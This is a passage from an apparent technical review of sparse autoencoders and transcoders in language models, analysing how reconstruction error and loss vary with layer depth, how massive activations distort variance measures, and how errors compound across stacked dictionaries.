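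$$\Delta_\ell \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, h_\ell \cdot V_\ell \cdot \mathrm{FVU}_\ell$$

where $V_\ell$ is the variance of the stream and $h_\ell$ is the average curvature of the loss along the dictionary's errors. Dictionaries at the same layer share the same $V_\ell$ and probably have a similar $h_\ell$, so the one with the lower FVU usually has the lower delta loss. Between layers, both quantities can change.

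Lawson and colleagues found that the stream's average length increases from layer to layer, so its variance generally grows with depth. This growth shouldn't raise the loss by itself, because the model normalises the stream before using it. After the last block, only a final normalisation and the output matrix remain, so multiplying the whole stream by $c$ there leaves the predictions unchanged. The variance rises by a factor of $c^2$, but the curvature falls by the same factor, so their product stays the same. At earlier layers this is only roughly true, because later sublayers add their own outputs to the stream.

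It is therefore simpler to treat $s_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} h_\ell V_\ell$ as a single quantity, the loss per unit of FVU. The last column of the GPT-2 table gives estimates of $s_\ell$, which fall from 3.3 at layer 4 to 1.9 at layer 9, then climb to 4.0 at layer 11. Late in the model, a given FVU adds more loss, so the loss can rise even as FVU falls.

FVU is no better at ranking models or kinds of dictionary by loss. The multi-layer dictionary for Llama 3.2 3B had an average FVU of 0.30, about three times that of the GPT-2 small dictionary, but less than half the delta loss. On Pythia-1.4B, the dictionaries Poduval and colleagues designed explained less variance than ordinary ones (78–86% against 82–90%) but preserved the loss better when spliced into several layers at once.

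### How massive activations distort the comparison

Massive activations can also make FVU misleading. These are extreme values that many models produce at the first token and sometimes at a few others. Early MLPs write them, and they help attention heads attend to those positions when there is little useful information elsewhere. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations cause a single direction to hold between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. FVU looks low wherever that direction dominates.

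In Pythia-1.4B, the direction's share falls from about 94% at layer 3 to 11% at the final layer. If a dictionary at each layer reproduced the direction exactly and missed 20% of everything else, its FVU would be $0.06 \times 0.2 = 0.012$ at layer 3 and $0.89 \times 0.2 = 0.178$ at the final layer. The final layer would seem about 15 times harder to reconstruct, although the two dictionaries would do equally well on the rest of the activation.

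A similar effect may explain the figures in *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, a model card for dictionaries at all 30 layers of a small open model. With identical training settings, explained variance was highest at layer 11 (98.9%) and lowest at the last layer (87.3%). The card doesn't separate out the dominant direction, so the last layer could also be harder to reconstruct for some other reason.

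How much massive activations distort FVU depends on how researchers prepare the data. Delisle and Tan compared the ordinary FVU of published dictionaries with their FVU outside the dominant direction. The FVU outside that direction was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the ordinary FVU for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, and the GPT-2 dictionaries from Gao and colleagues. The ratio was about 1.5 for a Pythia suite, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 99 for Qwen Scope with extreme activations included. Removing the 0.8% of Qwen activations with the largest norms lowered the Qwen Scope ratio to about 1.03.

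Gao and colleagues largely avoid the problem by rescaling every activation to the same length before encoding it. For one of their dictionaries, FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the ordinary figure on the raw activations but only 1.03 times after rescaling. Massive activations therefore can't explain why Gao and colleagues' reconstruction error falls at the end of GPT-2. The large values at the first position disappear in the final layer, which removes an easily reconstructed part of the activation and should raise the error. The error may fall because the stream contains less there, as Lawson and colleagues' account of the last layer implies. What remains feeds directly into the model's prediction, so small errors in it raise the loss considerably.

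Rescaling doesn't solve the problem at the first position. In most layers of GPT-2, activations there are more than ten times as long as elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that at these layers, splices damaged the prediction at the first position more than at others, even though the normalised error there was lower. This could happen if most of the length serves later attention and only a small part helps to predict the next token. In an activation ten times the usual length, that part might account for about 1% of the squared length, so a dictionary could lose all of it and still have a normalised error of only 1%.

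Massive activations can also raise the loss itself. TopK gives every token the same number of active latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that ordinary dictionaries used about 63 of their 64 active latents on features at least partly aligned with the dominant direction, leaving almost none for everything else. When they let this direction bypass the dictionary and trained the latents only on the rest, splicing did up to 44% less damage at the same TopK sparsity. This problem should be worst in the middle of a model and mostly disappear at a final layer like Pythia-1.4B's, so it probably makes the rise in loss with depth look smaller.

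Massive activations might also contribute to the difficult early layers. In GPT-2, the activation at the first position has an ordinary length in the earliest layers and an extreme one soon afterwards, and Bloom's small peak is at layer 3. If the same thing happens in Qwen3-1.7B around layers 2 to 4, dictionaries there would have to reproduce a large signal that later attention depends on. This is speculative, but training dictionaries with the bypass at those layers would be a simple test. The peak should shrink if massive activations cause it, but remain if the cause is stronger feature mixing.

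### What could cause the rise?

One explanation is that late activations contain more features than a fixed L0 can represent. If so, FVU should rise with depth at equal L0, and extra latents should help most in late layers. Much of the evidence fits. FVU rises between layers 6 and 22 of Gemma 2 2B, and LLaDA's deep layers need more active latents. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, raising L0 from 29 to 123 cuts delta loss by about 70%. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report for Bloom's dictionaries, recommends larger dictionaries for later layers, partly because latents there fire more often.

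The number of features alone can't explain the loss in GPT-2's last layers, though. If it could, two dictionaries with equal FVU should raise the loss by about the same amount, and those at layers 7 and 11 clearly don't. Insufficient training is also an unlikely cause. Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries on earlier layers need noticeably more tokens to converge, so a fixed training budget should hurt the early layers more.

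The number of blocks still to come could matter in two opposite ways. Later blocks might repair an error, for example by fetching the missing information again from another position. A late error would then do more harm because fewer blocks remain to correct it. Or later blocks might amplify an error by computing new outputs from corrupted inputs, in which case a late error would do less harm. A crude model covers both cases. If $n_\ell$ blocks remain after layer $\ell$, and each multiplies the squared relative error by $\gamma$, then

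$$\Delta_\ell \approx c \cdot \mathrm{FVU}_\ell \cdot \gamma^{\,n_\ell}$$

where $c$ is the loss per unit of squared relative error at the model's output. Blocks amplify errors if $\gamma$ is above 1 and repair them if it is below 1.

In Bloom's figures, $\gamma$ differs between parts of GPT-2. Between layers 4 and 9, the loss per unit of FVU falls by about 43% over five blocks, so $\gamma$ is about 1.12. Between layers 9 and 11, it roughly doubles over two blocks, so $\gamma$ is about 0.68. If these estimates are taken at face value, the middle blocks amplify errors slightly, while the last ones each remove about a third of the squared error. FVU at layer 0 is only 0.009, which would explain why early splices do so little damage even if their errors grow on the way through the model.

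Both estimates have other possible explanations. Bloom's FVU is computed on unrescaled activations, so massive activations may distort it. If the dominant direction's share of the variance shrinks gradually from layer 4 to layer 9, FVU would rise without the dictionaries getting worse at anything that matters, and the apparent amplification would be an artefact. At the end of the model, the loss per unit of FVU could rise even if later blocks repair nothing. Middle layers may carry much information that the rest of the model hardly uses, so that errors in it are harmless from the start, whereas most of what remains in the stream in the last layers affects the prediction. These figures can't distinguish this explanation from repair by later blocks.

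Gemma Scope would allow a better test without any new training. For each layer, one could choose the sparsity level at which a dictionary of a given width reaches the same FVU, say 0.2, and then compare delta losses. Massive activations have little effect on FVU in that suite. If the loss were about the same at every depth, the number of features would be enough to explain the rise. If it still increased, late layers must be more sensitive to errors of the same relative size. As a control, adding random noise of a fixed relative size at each layer would show how much of that sensitivity is specific to the directions of the dictionaries' errors.

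## Which layers are hardest for MLP and attention dictionaries?

MLP dictionaries reconstruct worst in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Attention outputs follow a less regular pattern. Both differ from the residual stream, where delta loss mostly rises with depth. But most of the sublayer results are FVUs, and the few exact delta losses suggest that middle layers are among those that add the least loss when replaced. A middle MLP supplies only a small part of the residual stream, so a poor reconstruction of it probably adds little loss.

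### Attention outputs

Kissane and colleagues trained an attention dictionary for every layer of GPT-2 small. The last column of the table is the share of latents they could explain in a sample of 30 per layer.

| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
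| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |

Recovery is lowest at layers 8 and 1, even though the dictionaries there use more latents than most. The first layer, layer 0, is by far the easiest, since three active latents recover 99% of the loss. The last layer also needs few latents.

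The differences in difficulty may be larger than these figures show. The team generally aimed to recover 80% of the loss at an L0 of about 20, which would make the results more similar across dictionaries. The dictionaries at layers 5 and 7 also have 49,152 latents, twice as many as the others, so those two layers may be harder than their results show.

The table can't show which attention layer raises the loss most when its dictionary replaces it, because the paper doesn't list the loss from ablating each layer. The dictionary at layer 0 recovers all but 1% of the loss from ablating that layer, and the one at layer 8 recovers all but 24%. Replacing layer 0 would still raise the loss more if ablating it raised the loss more than 24 times as much as ablating layer 8.

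Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the attention and MLP outputs of GPT-2 small. Normalised reconstruction error for these outputs peaked around layer 6, and the attention error fell sharply at the last layer. This drop is consistent with the low L0 and high recovery at layer 11 in the table. However, they measured downstream loss by depth only for the residual stream, so their results don't show how much poor reconstruction of an attention or MLP output affects that loss.

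*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports one clear outlier among the attention dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B. At layer 2, the dictionary with about 65,000 latents explains unusually little variance at L0 values of both 80 and 160. The paper suggests that attention patterns are less stable this early, and that a wider dictionary splits features into fragments. But a wider dictionary should be able to reconstruct at least as well at the same L0, so a training failure seems just as likely.

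### MLP outputs

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, each trained with 50 active latents per token. They cover all 32 layers in four positions: the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output, and a transcoder for the MLP. Each position has two widths, about 32,000 and 128,000 latents.

They plot L0, explained variance and delta loss for every dictionary, but discuss the results mainly by site. Residual dictionaries generally did best on all three measures. This conflicts with the results for Gemma and Pythia, where replacing the residual stream raised the loss most. The wider residual dictionary at layer 15 of Llama has a delta loss of 0.162 nats.

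He et al. conjecture that several layers may each write part of the same feature. Each sublayer's output would then contain only a fragment of the feature, which a dictionary could treat as noise. This could explain why dictionaries reconstruct sublayer outputs poorly, but it's less clear why it would make their delta loss higher, since each sublayer supplies so little of the residual stream.

They also calculate explained variance from the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation, without first subtracting the mean, so it is not quite one minus FVU. If the mean accounts for half of the squared length and the dictionary misses 20% of the variance around it, the reported explained variance is 90%, although FVU is 0.20. If the mean's share changes from layer to layer, so does this discrepancy.

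In Qwen3-4B, autoencoders for the MLP outputs explain notably less variance in the middle layers. The authors suggest that those MLPs encode more complex and entangled features. An autoencoder receives the output it has to reconstruct, so the difficulty of the middle layers can't come only from having to predict an MLP's output from its input, as a transcoder must.

The most detailed profile is for a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read the MLP input at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 32,768 latents per layer. When every layer had exactly ten active latents, FVU was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 (counting from one), and under 4% in the last layer.

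Each layer has ten active latents, but its reconstruction can also use active latents from earlier layers. The first MLP output is reconstructed from only ten active latents, the sixteenth from up to 160, and the last from up to 360. The middle layers are hard to reconstruct even though they have far more latents available than the first layers. The last MLP's low error is weaker evidence that it is easy to reconstruct, since its reconstruction can use every active latent in the model.

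### Moving the budget between layers

If some layers are harder than others, giving them all the same number of latents is probably wasteful. Zhuo and colleagues instead fixed the total at 360 per token and let the transcoder choose where to use them. For each token, the selection works as follows:

1. Each layer's encoder computes a pre-activation $z_i^l$ for every latent $i$ at layer $l$, and negative values become zero.
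2. Each result is multiplied by the length of everything the latent would write per unit of activation. If $w_i^{l \to l'}$ is the direction it writes to layer $l'$, and $L$ is the number of layers, the score is

$$s_i^l = \max(z_i^l, 0)\cdot\left\lVert\left[w_i^{l\to l};\,w_i^{l\to l+1};\,\dots;\,w_i^{l\to L}\right]\right\rVert_2$$

3. The scores from all 36 layers, about 1.2 million in total, go into one ranking.
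4. The 360 latents with the highest scores stay active, with their original activations rather than their scores. All the others become zero.
5. The reconstruction of each MLP output is the sum of what the active latents at that layer and earlier ones write to it.

The score favours latents that make large contributions to several layers. The number of outputs a latent can write to falls from 36 at layer 1 to one at layer 36.

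| Layers | FVU with ten latents each | Latents when the budget can move | Change in FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few | 5–12% | 13.8 at layer 3 | Down 2.0 points at layer 1 |
| 15 to 19 | Over 40% | Peak of 14.4 at layer 16 | Down 1.3 to 1.6 points |
| Last nine | About 25% near the end, under 4% at layer 36 | Falls to 0.9 at layer 36 | Up by at most 2.2 points, at layer 35 |

Between layers 5 and 27, the number of latents a layer received correlated strongly ($r = 0.85$) with its FVU under the fixed budget. The first layers received more latents than expected from their low FVU. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early latents being able to help with all the later layers with little extra overhead. The last layers received few because latents from earlier layers already reconstruct part of their output.

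A JumpReLU version, which can also distribute its latents freely, peaked at layer 16 too, so the concentration in the middle is not specific to the ranking rule. The JumpReLU allocation was more extreme, ranging from 1.35 to 28.49 latents per layer.

Moving the budget reduced FVU in 27 layers and increased it in the last nine. The average over all 36 fell modestly, from 27.64% to 27.07%, and scores for circuit analysis also improved. In the same study, FVU scaled as the budget to the power −0.13, so the flexible version would need about 15% fewer latents to match the fixed version's FVU.

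Letting the budget also move between tokens, so that all the tokens in a training batch share it, worked less well in practice. FVU was 26.98% during training, slightly better than with a fixed total per token. At inference there is no such batch to rank, so each latent needs a fixed threshold. The estimated thresholds were too high, which left only 289 latents active on average and raised FVU to 29.04%.

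The paper reports no delta losses, so we can't tell from it whether the trade between layers lowers the model's loss. The training objective adds up the squared errors of all layers after scaling their outputs to the same average length, so an error in the last layer counts no more than an error of the same relative size in a middle layer.

The published figures give a rough limit on how much this could matter. The average fell by 0.57 points, which is about 20.5 points in total over 36 layers. FVU rose by at most 2.2 points in each of the last nine layers, or 19.8 points in total. If it rose by that much, it must have fallen by about 40 points across the other 27 layers, roughly twice the rise, and a smaller rise would make that ratio larger. If losses from different layers simply add up, the trade would therefore harm the model only if a point of FVU in the last nine layers raised the loss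 more than twice as much as a point elsewhere. That is plausible, because the loss per unit of FVU roughly doubled over the last two layers of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

### Do the hardest layers raise the loss most?

The available evidence suggests that MLP dictionaries don't raise the loss most at the middle layers. In the Gated paper's results for Gemma-7B, they raise it less at layers 13 and 20 than at layer 6, despite using slightly fewer latents there. They raise it by far the most at the last layer, though dead latents may inflate that increase. Without FVUs, we can't tell whether the middle layers of Gemma-7B are the hardest to reconstruct.

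In the Qwen3 results, too, better reconstruction does not always come with lower delta loss. In Qwen3-4B, the MLP dictionaries reconstruct worse than the attention dictionaries in the middle layers, yet splicing in the MLP dictionaries generally preserves the model's performance better. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally lowered delta loss. The extra active latents seem to capture directions that contain little variance but matter to later layers.

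The first MLP is a good test case because its output is easy to reconstruct, but errors in it may raise the loss substantially. Every later block can read that output, which is one of only three terms in the stream after the first block, compared with 33 after the sixteenth. If the terms had equal variance and were uncorrelated, as in the earlier estimate, an FVU of 5–12% in the first MLP would be an error of 1.7–4% of the stream's variance, while an FVU of 40% at layer 16 would be an error of only 1.2%. By this estimate, the first MLP's reconstruction would disturb the stream more, despite its much lower FVU.

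The closest test of this prediction only partly supports it. In Qwen3-1.7B, MLP dictionaries in the first two layers recover most of the model's performance. Recovery then gets much worse in layers 2 to 4, counting from zero, and gradually improves through the rest of the model. Replacing an MLP therefore hurts performance most near the start of the model, but not at the first layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes no matching drop in the variance its MLP dictionaries explain at layers 2 to 4. Residual-stream dictionaries also perform poorly at these layers.

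Massive activations might explain the MLP results as well as the problems in the residual stream. If the MLPs in layers 2 to 4 write these activations, a dictionary could reconstruct ordinary tokens well and still worsen predictions across the whole passage by getting one position wrong. Repeating the splices with the first position left untouched would test this. If the explanation is right, the loss at those layers should fall sharply.

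The low FVUs in Qwen3-8B's early layers don't rule this out. In both training and evaluation, Zhuo and colleagues discarded any token whose activations at any layer were more than 20 times the average length, and almost all were first tokens. Their figures therefore measure how well the transcoder copies the early MLPs on ordinary text, not whether it can reproduce the extreme values.

None of these studies gives an exact delta loss for the first MLP alone. Lieberum and colleagues released MLP dictionaries for Gemma 2, so one could measure it without new training. One could splice in each dictionary separately, record FVU and delta loss on the same text, and check whether the layers rank in the same order on both measures.

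## How does an error at one layer affect the dictionaries after it?

When several dictionaries run together in a model, the later ones receive activations that already contain the errors of the earlier ones. An error can shrink or grow in the blocks between two dictionaries, and it can make the next dictionary less accurate. In GPT-2 small, splicing in one residual-stream dictionary made most of the later ones reconstruct worse. The total damage also depends on whether dictionaries at different layers make similar errors. Published results address this similarity only indirectly.

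### How errors build up

Suppose a model runs residual-stream dictionaries $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ at three layers, with sequential replacement. Let $x_k$ be the clean activation at dictionary $k$, and let $F_k$ be the blocks between dictionary $k$ and the next one, so that $x_{k+1} = F_k(x_k)$. Each symbol covers all token positions, because attention can spread an error from one token to later ones.

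Dictionary $k$ receives an altered activation $\tilde{x}_k$ and writes $D_k(\tilde{x}_k)$ to the stream, which then deviates from its clean value by $\delta_k = D_k(\tilde{x}_k) - x_k$. The next dictionary receives $\tilde{x}_{k+1} = F_k(x_k + \delta_k)$, and the deviation after it is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \underbrace{F_k(x_k + \delta_k) - F_k(x_k)}_{\text{carried deviation}} + \underbrace{D_{k+1}(\tilde{x}_{k+1}) - \tilde{x}_{k+1}}_{\text{new error}}$$

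This equation is exact. The carried deviation is what the earlier errors have become after passing through the blocks, and the new error is dictionary $k+1$'s reconstruction error on its altered input.

To follow the sizes, let $q_k$ be the mean squared length of $\delta_k$ divided by the variance of the clean activations. The carrying factor $\gamma$ is the number by which the blocks multiply $q_k$. If the carried deviation and the new error are uncorrelated, their squared lengths add:

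$$q_{k+1} = \gamma\, q_k + \epsilon_{k+1}$$

Here $\epsilon_{k+1}$ is the size of the new error in the same units. It equals the dictionary's FVU on clean inputs and is probably larger on altered ones. A simple way to allow for this is to set $\epsilon_{k+1} = \mathrm{FVU}_{k+1} + \beta\gamma q_k$, so that the new error grows with the incoming deviation.

The table follows three dictionaries that each have an FVU of 0.10.

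| Carrying factor $\gamma$ | Sensitivity to altered inputs $\beta$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.219 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.205 | 0.315 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.475 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.325 | 0.831 |

With $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0$, $q$ levels off and would never exceed $0.10/(1-0.7) = 0.33$, however many dictionaries were added. With $\gamma = 1.5$, it grows without limit, at least until the deviation is so large that a constant $\gamma$ no longer makes sense. Sensitivity to altered inputs can remove the limit even when the blocks damp errors, because each step multiplies the deviation by $\gamma(1+\beta)$, which is 1.05 in the second row.

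The carrying factor also determines which dictionary contributes most. With $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, the last dictionary contributes 0.100 of the final 0.219 and the first contributes 0.049. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the first contributes 0.225 of the final 0.475.

*Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) makes a similar argument about pruned language models, where removing weights causes an error at every layer. It proves that a larger error at one layer usually raises the lower bound on the error at the next, and recommends pruning early layers less to prevent an "explosion" of error. This is good advice if $\gamma$ is above 1. But the lower bound can also rise when $\gamma$ is below 1, in which case early errors fade and pruning the later layers less would work better.

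### Do the blocks in between damp errors?

The carrying factor $\gamma$ can be below 1 even if later sublayers don't correct the error. The skip connection passes a deviation on unchanged, while later sublayers add their own outputs to the stream. If the stream's variance doubles between two dictionaries and the deviation doesn't change the sublayers' outputs, $\gamma$ is 0.5.

Sublayers do react, though, and their reaction seems to depend on depth. *Chaos in reason* (2026) started a model from slightly different versions of one token's vector and followed the differences from layer to layer. The differences grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. This roughly matches the crude estimates from Bloom's GPT-2 figures, where $\gamma$ was slightly above 1 in the middle of the model and below 1 at the end. The result also makes it more likely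 that GPT-2's last blocks really reduce errors, although the experiment used different perturbations.

Other experiments also find recovery. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved the residual stream to distant points and let the model continue. The stream returned towards its usual path more reliably when moved at middle layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a fixed vector to the stream and found that the cosine similarity between the altered and original streams rose back towards 1, while the deviation's projection onto the added vector decayed exponentially. The paper attributes this to active damping. But dilution by later outputs could explain the rising similarity, and the projection would also decay if the deviation merely turned into other directions, so active damping may not be the full explanation.

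The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated an early-layer activation towards various directions without changing its length and measured the effect near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect. As the rotation increased, the model responded sooner to a direction for a single concept, such as gender or wealth, than to a mixture of two. They modelled the response to a perturbation $v$ as a function of

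$$\sum_i w_i\, |f_i \cdot v|^p$$

where the $f_i$ are candidate feature directions and the $w_i$ are their weights. If $p = 2$, single features have no special status. They found a $p$ of about 2.3 for concept directions across six models, a smaller value that was still above 2 for the latent directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary, and about 2 for random directions.

The effect is small. If the model is equally sensitive to two features and $p$ is 2.3, an even mixture of them needs to be only about 5% larger than a perturbation along one of them to produce the same response. An error that drops one whole feature may therefore affect later layers slightly more than an equally large error spread over several.

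Random noise is still a poor substitute for a dictionary's errors. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts a finding by Wes Gurnee that these errors raise the loss more than random perturbations of the same length. Later work found that the gap disappears for perturbations along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. An estimate of $\gamma$ from random noise would probably be too low.

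Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) offer more direct evidence from GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They compared an ordinary dictionary at layer 6 with one trained to preserve the model's predictions and its activations at later layers. The second dictionary made larger errors at layer 6, but caused almost the same deviations at later layers as the ordinary one. More of its error must have been in directions that the following blocks damp or do not use.

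They found one such direction at layer 10. A dictionary trained in this way reproduced it poorly except at the first token, with a correlation of 0.26 between the original and reconstructed values. Yet replacing that component of the activation with its value from another text changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01. The ordinary dictionary reproduced the direction faithfully and had a cluster of hundreds of latents pointing partly away from it.

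### How later dictionaries respond to altered inputs

In an experiment on Bloom's GPT-2 small dictionaries, researchers replaced the residual stream at one layer, ran the rest of the model, and had the dictionary at every later layer reconstruct the altered activations. They compared each later dictionary's squared error and L0 on these activations with its values on clean ones. Excluding the start-of-text marker, they averaged over only the first 100 tokens, because the dictionaries were trained on 128-token passages and reconstruct badly beyond that length.

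Replacing an early layer tended to increase the error of the later dictionaries. Layer 9's error rose whichever earlier layer the researchers replaced, and layer 3's rose especially when they replaced layer 2. They suggested that layer 9 might do something essential that all the earlier dictionaries fail to preserve, but said they didn't understand the results well.

Single-layer splices don't reveal the problem at layer 9. In Bloom's results, delta loss at layer 9 is 0.15 nats, the same as at layers 7 and 8. Layer 3 does have a small peak in delta loss in those results. But its dictionary also has an FVU of only 0.03 on clean inputs, so a fairly small absolute increase in error would be a large relative increase.

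Most of the replacements also raised L0 in later dictionaries. Errors in the input can push latents over their activation thresholds, so the dictionary uses more latents for the same text and still reconstructs it worse. A TopK dictionary has a fixed L0, so a latent activated by an error takes the place of another one, and the damage shows up only in the reconstruction.

The replacements usually made later activations slightly shorter, but replacing layer 0 lengthened activations at all later layers, and activations at layer 11 were typically longer after any replacement. Shortening is a known side effect of the L1 penalty that Bloom used, which penalizes large latent activations. Where activations got shorter, the relative error must have risen somewhat more than the raw squared error.

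Shortening can be extreme in dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues compared such a dictionary at layer 6 with an ordinary one. Both raised the loss by about 0.14 nats, but the prediction-trained dictionary's reconstructions had only 31% of the original length outside the first position, compared with 92% for the ordinary one. The shortening does little harm to the model's predictions because the model normalises the stream before each sublayer reads it. It might do much more harm to the reconstructions of an ordinary dictionary a few layers later, since the deviations there were also far larger. A low delta loss for a single splice therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary will work well in a stack.

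One remedy is to remove the predictable part of the deviation before the next dictionary reads it. The dictionaries that Poduval and colleagues designed do this with a linear map $A$ and a constant $c$, fitted to predict the clean activation at one selected layer from the one before. If $\hat{x}_k$ is the reconstruction at the previous layer, the next dictionary encodes

$$\tilde{x}_{k+1} - (A\hat{x}_k + c)$$

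up to a rescaling. Suppose the blocks in between turn the deviation $\delta_k$ into exactly $A\delta_k$. The subtraction then cancels it, and the dictionary reads the same input as in a clean run. But the method adds $A\hat{x}_k + c$ back afterwards, so the carried deviation remains in the stream. This design reduces the sensitivity $\beta$ and leaves $\gamma$ alone.

One could also train dictionaries from the start on inputs altered by earlier errors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) includes transcoders for a four-layer model, trained in three ways to match its predictions: one layer at a time, all layers together on clean inputs, and all layers together with earlier errors passed on to the later transcoders.

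### Stacks of residual dictionaries and stacks of sublayer dictionaries

Residual-stream dictionaries work in series, because each one replaces the whole stream. Information that a dictionary fails to encode is lost at that position, and later blocks can recover it only if the reconstruction at another position kept it. MLP and attention dictionaries work more in parallel. Each adds a separate error, but the stream still carries the embedding and the outputs of every component that the experimenter left in place, so later blocks can draw on much of the original signal.

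The equation for $\delta_{k+1}$ also holds for a stack of MLP dictionaries, with the dictionary's error in the MLP output as the new error, but this error is much smaller relative to the stream than a residual dictionary's. In the earlier illustration, the stream has a variance of 100, the MLP output has a variance of 1, and both dictionaries have an FVU of 0.2, so a residual dictionary adds a relative squared error of 0.2 and an MLP dictionary adds 0.002. If $\gamma$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0 and the errors are uncorrelated, replacing the MLPs in all 26 blocks of Gemma 2 2B would produce a total of 0.052, about a quarter of the error from one residual dictionary.

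That estimate relies heavily on the errors being uncorrelated. If all 26 errors pointed in the same direction, their lengths would add instead of their squared lengths, and the total squared error would be $26^2 \times 0.002 = 1.35$ times the variance of the whole stream.

Series stacks may have one advantage. If the incoming deviation is noise that matches none of a residual dictionary's latents, the dictionary may leave it out of its reconstruction and bring the stream closer to its clean value. An MLP dictionary can't clean the stream this way because it only adds to what is already there. The GPT-2 results don't show whether residual dictionaries do this, because they give each dictionary's error relative to its altered input rather than the distance between the result and the clean activation.

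Experiments on vision transformers show how errors can build up in a parallel stack. These models split an image into patches and add a class token that gathers information for the final classification. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on clean activations and then ran them in sequence, so that later layers received the effects of earlier errors. The paper reports almost unchanged accuracy when the transcoders replaced the MLPs at every layer for the class token only. Accuracy fell clearly when they replaced the MLPs for all tokens, unless only the last layers were replaced. Errors at the patches in early layers built up the most. Replacing the MLPs for the class token alone may work because attention keeps supplying it with information from patches whose MLPs are intact.

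### Why teacher forcing can't test a residual stack

When ordinary residual dictionaries replace the stream at every position, a teacher-forced stack has the same delta loss as its last dictionary alone, because that dictionary overwrites the earlier ones' output. Earlier errors can't reach later blocks through attention either, because attention in those blocks reads only the stream after the last splice.

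For example, the dictionaries at layers 4, 7 and 11 in Bloom's results have delta losses of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.27 nats. These add up to 0.56, but a teacher-forced splice of all three would have a delta loss of 0.27, because the first two have no effect on the output, not because the dictionaries compensate for one another's errors. Likewise, every set of layers in Poduval and colleagues' tests of different spacings in Gemma 2 9B ends at layer 26, so teacher forcing can't show how spacing affects a stack of ordinary dictionaries.

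The argument still holds if every splice skips the first position. In a left-to-right model, the first token attends only to itself, so its activations stay free of dictionary errors. Skipping a later position matters because the token there can attend to earlier positions that the dictionaries have altered. Its residual stream then carries their errors past the last splice.

Teacher forcing is more informative at MLP and attention sites, where one reconstruction doesn't overwrite another. If dictionaries replace every MLP and attention output in this mode, the final residual stream differs from its clean value by exactly the sum of their errors, which later layers neither amplify nor damp. If they replace only the MLP outputs, the attention sublayers still compute their outputs from the altered stream.

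Comparing teacher forcing with sequential replacement shows how much it matters that replaced components respond to earlier errors. A real MLP might partly correct an error in its input, and a good transcoder might copy this behaviour, but a reconstruction of the clean output can't. Sequential replacement could therefore do less damage than teacher forcing in some models.

### Are errors at different layers independent?

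The simple formula for $q_{k+1}$ assumes that the carried deviation is uncorrelated with the new error. This assumption may well be false, because dictionaries at neighbouring layers have similar training and read similar activations. Correlation could make the total error larger or smaller.

Suppose the blocks between two residual dictionaries leave the stream unchanged. If both dictionaries drop the same content, worth 10% of the variance, the second removes nothing more, so the total error is 0.10 instead of the 0.20 you would get by adding their errors. If both instead shorten the stream by 10%, its length falls to 0.9 and then 0.81 of the original. The squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.036, whereas uncorrelated errors of that size would give 0.02.

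At sublayer sites, the combined error is larger when several dictionaries drop the same content. Suppose two MLPs each write part of the same feature, as He and colleagues conjectured, and each part is one unit long. If both dictionaries drop their part, the stream is missing two units, so the squared error is 4, twice what uncorrelated errors of the same size would give.

Engels and colleagues provide the best available evidence on the size of such correlations. They first tried to predict a dictionary's error from the activation it reads. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector, which suggests that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The shortening of reconstructions explains only part of this predictable error. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, but the predictable error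 has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so roughly a quarter of the error's squared length lies along the activation.

They then tried to predict the error of a residual dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from neighbouring dictionaries' *reconstructions*. These were reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs that the model adds to it. Each predicted only 6–10% of the error, and 4–14% of the part that isn't a linear function of the layer-20 activation.

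The errors could be related despite these low figures, because a reconstruction leaves out exactly what its dictionary missed. If two dictionaries miss the same content, the earlier dictionary's error would predict the later one's error, but the earlier reconstruction might not.

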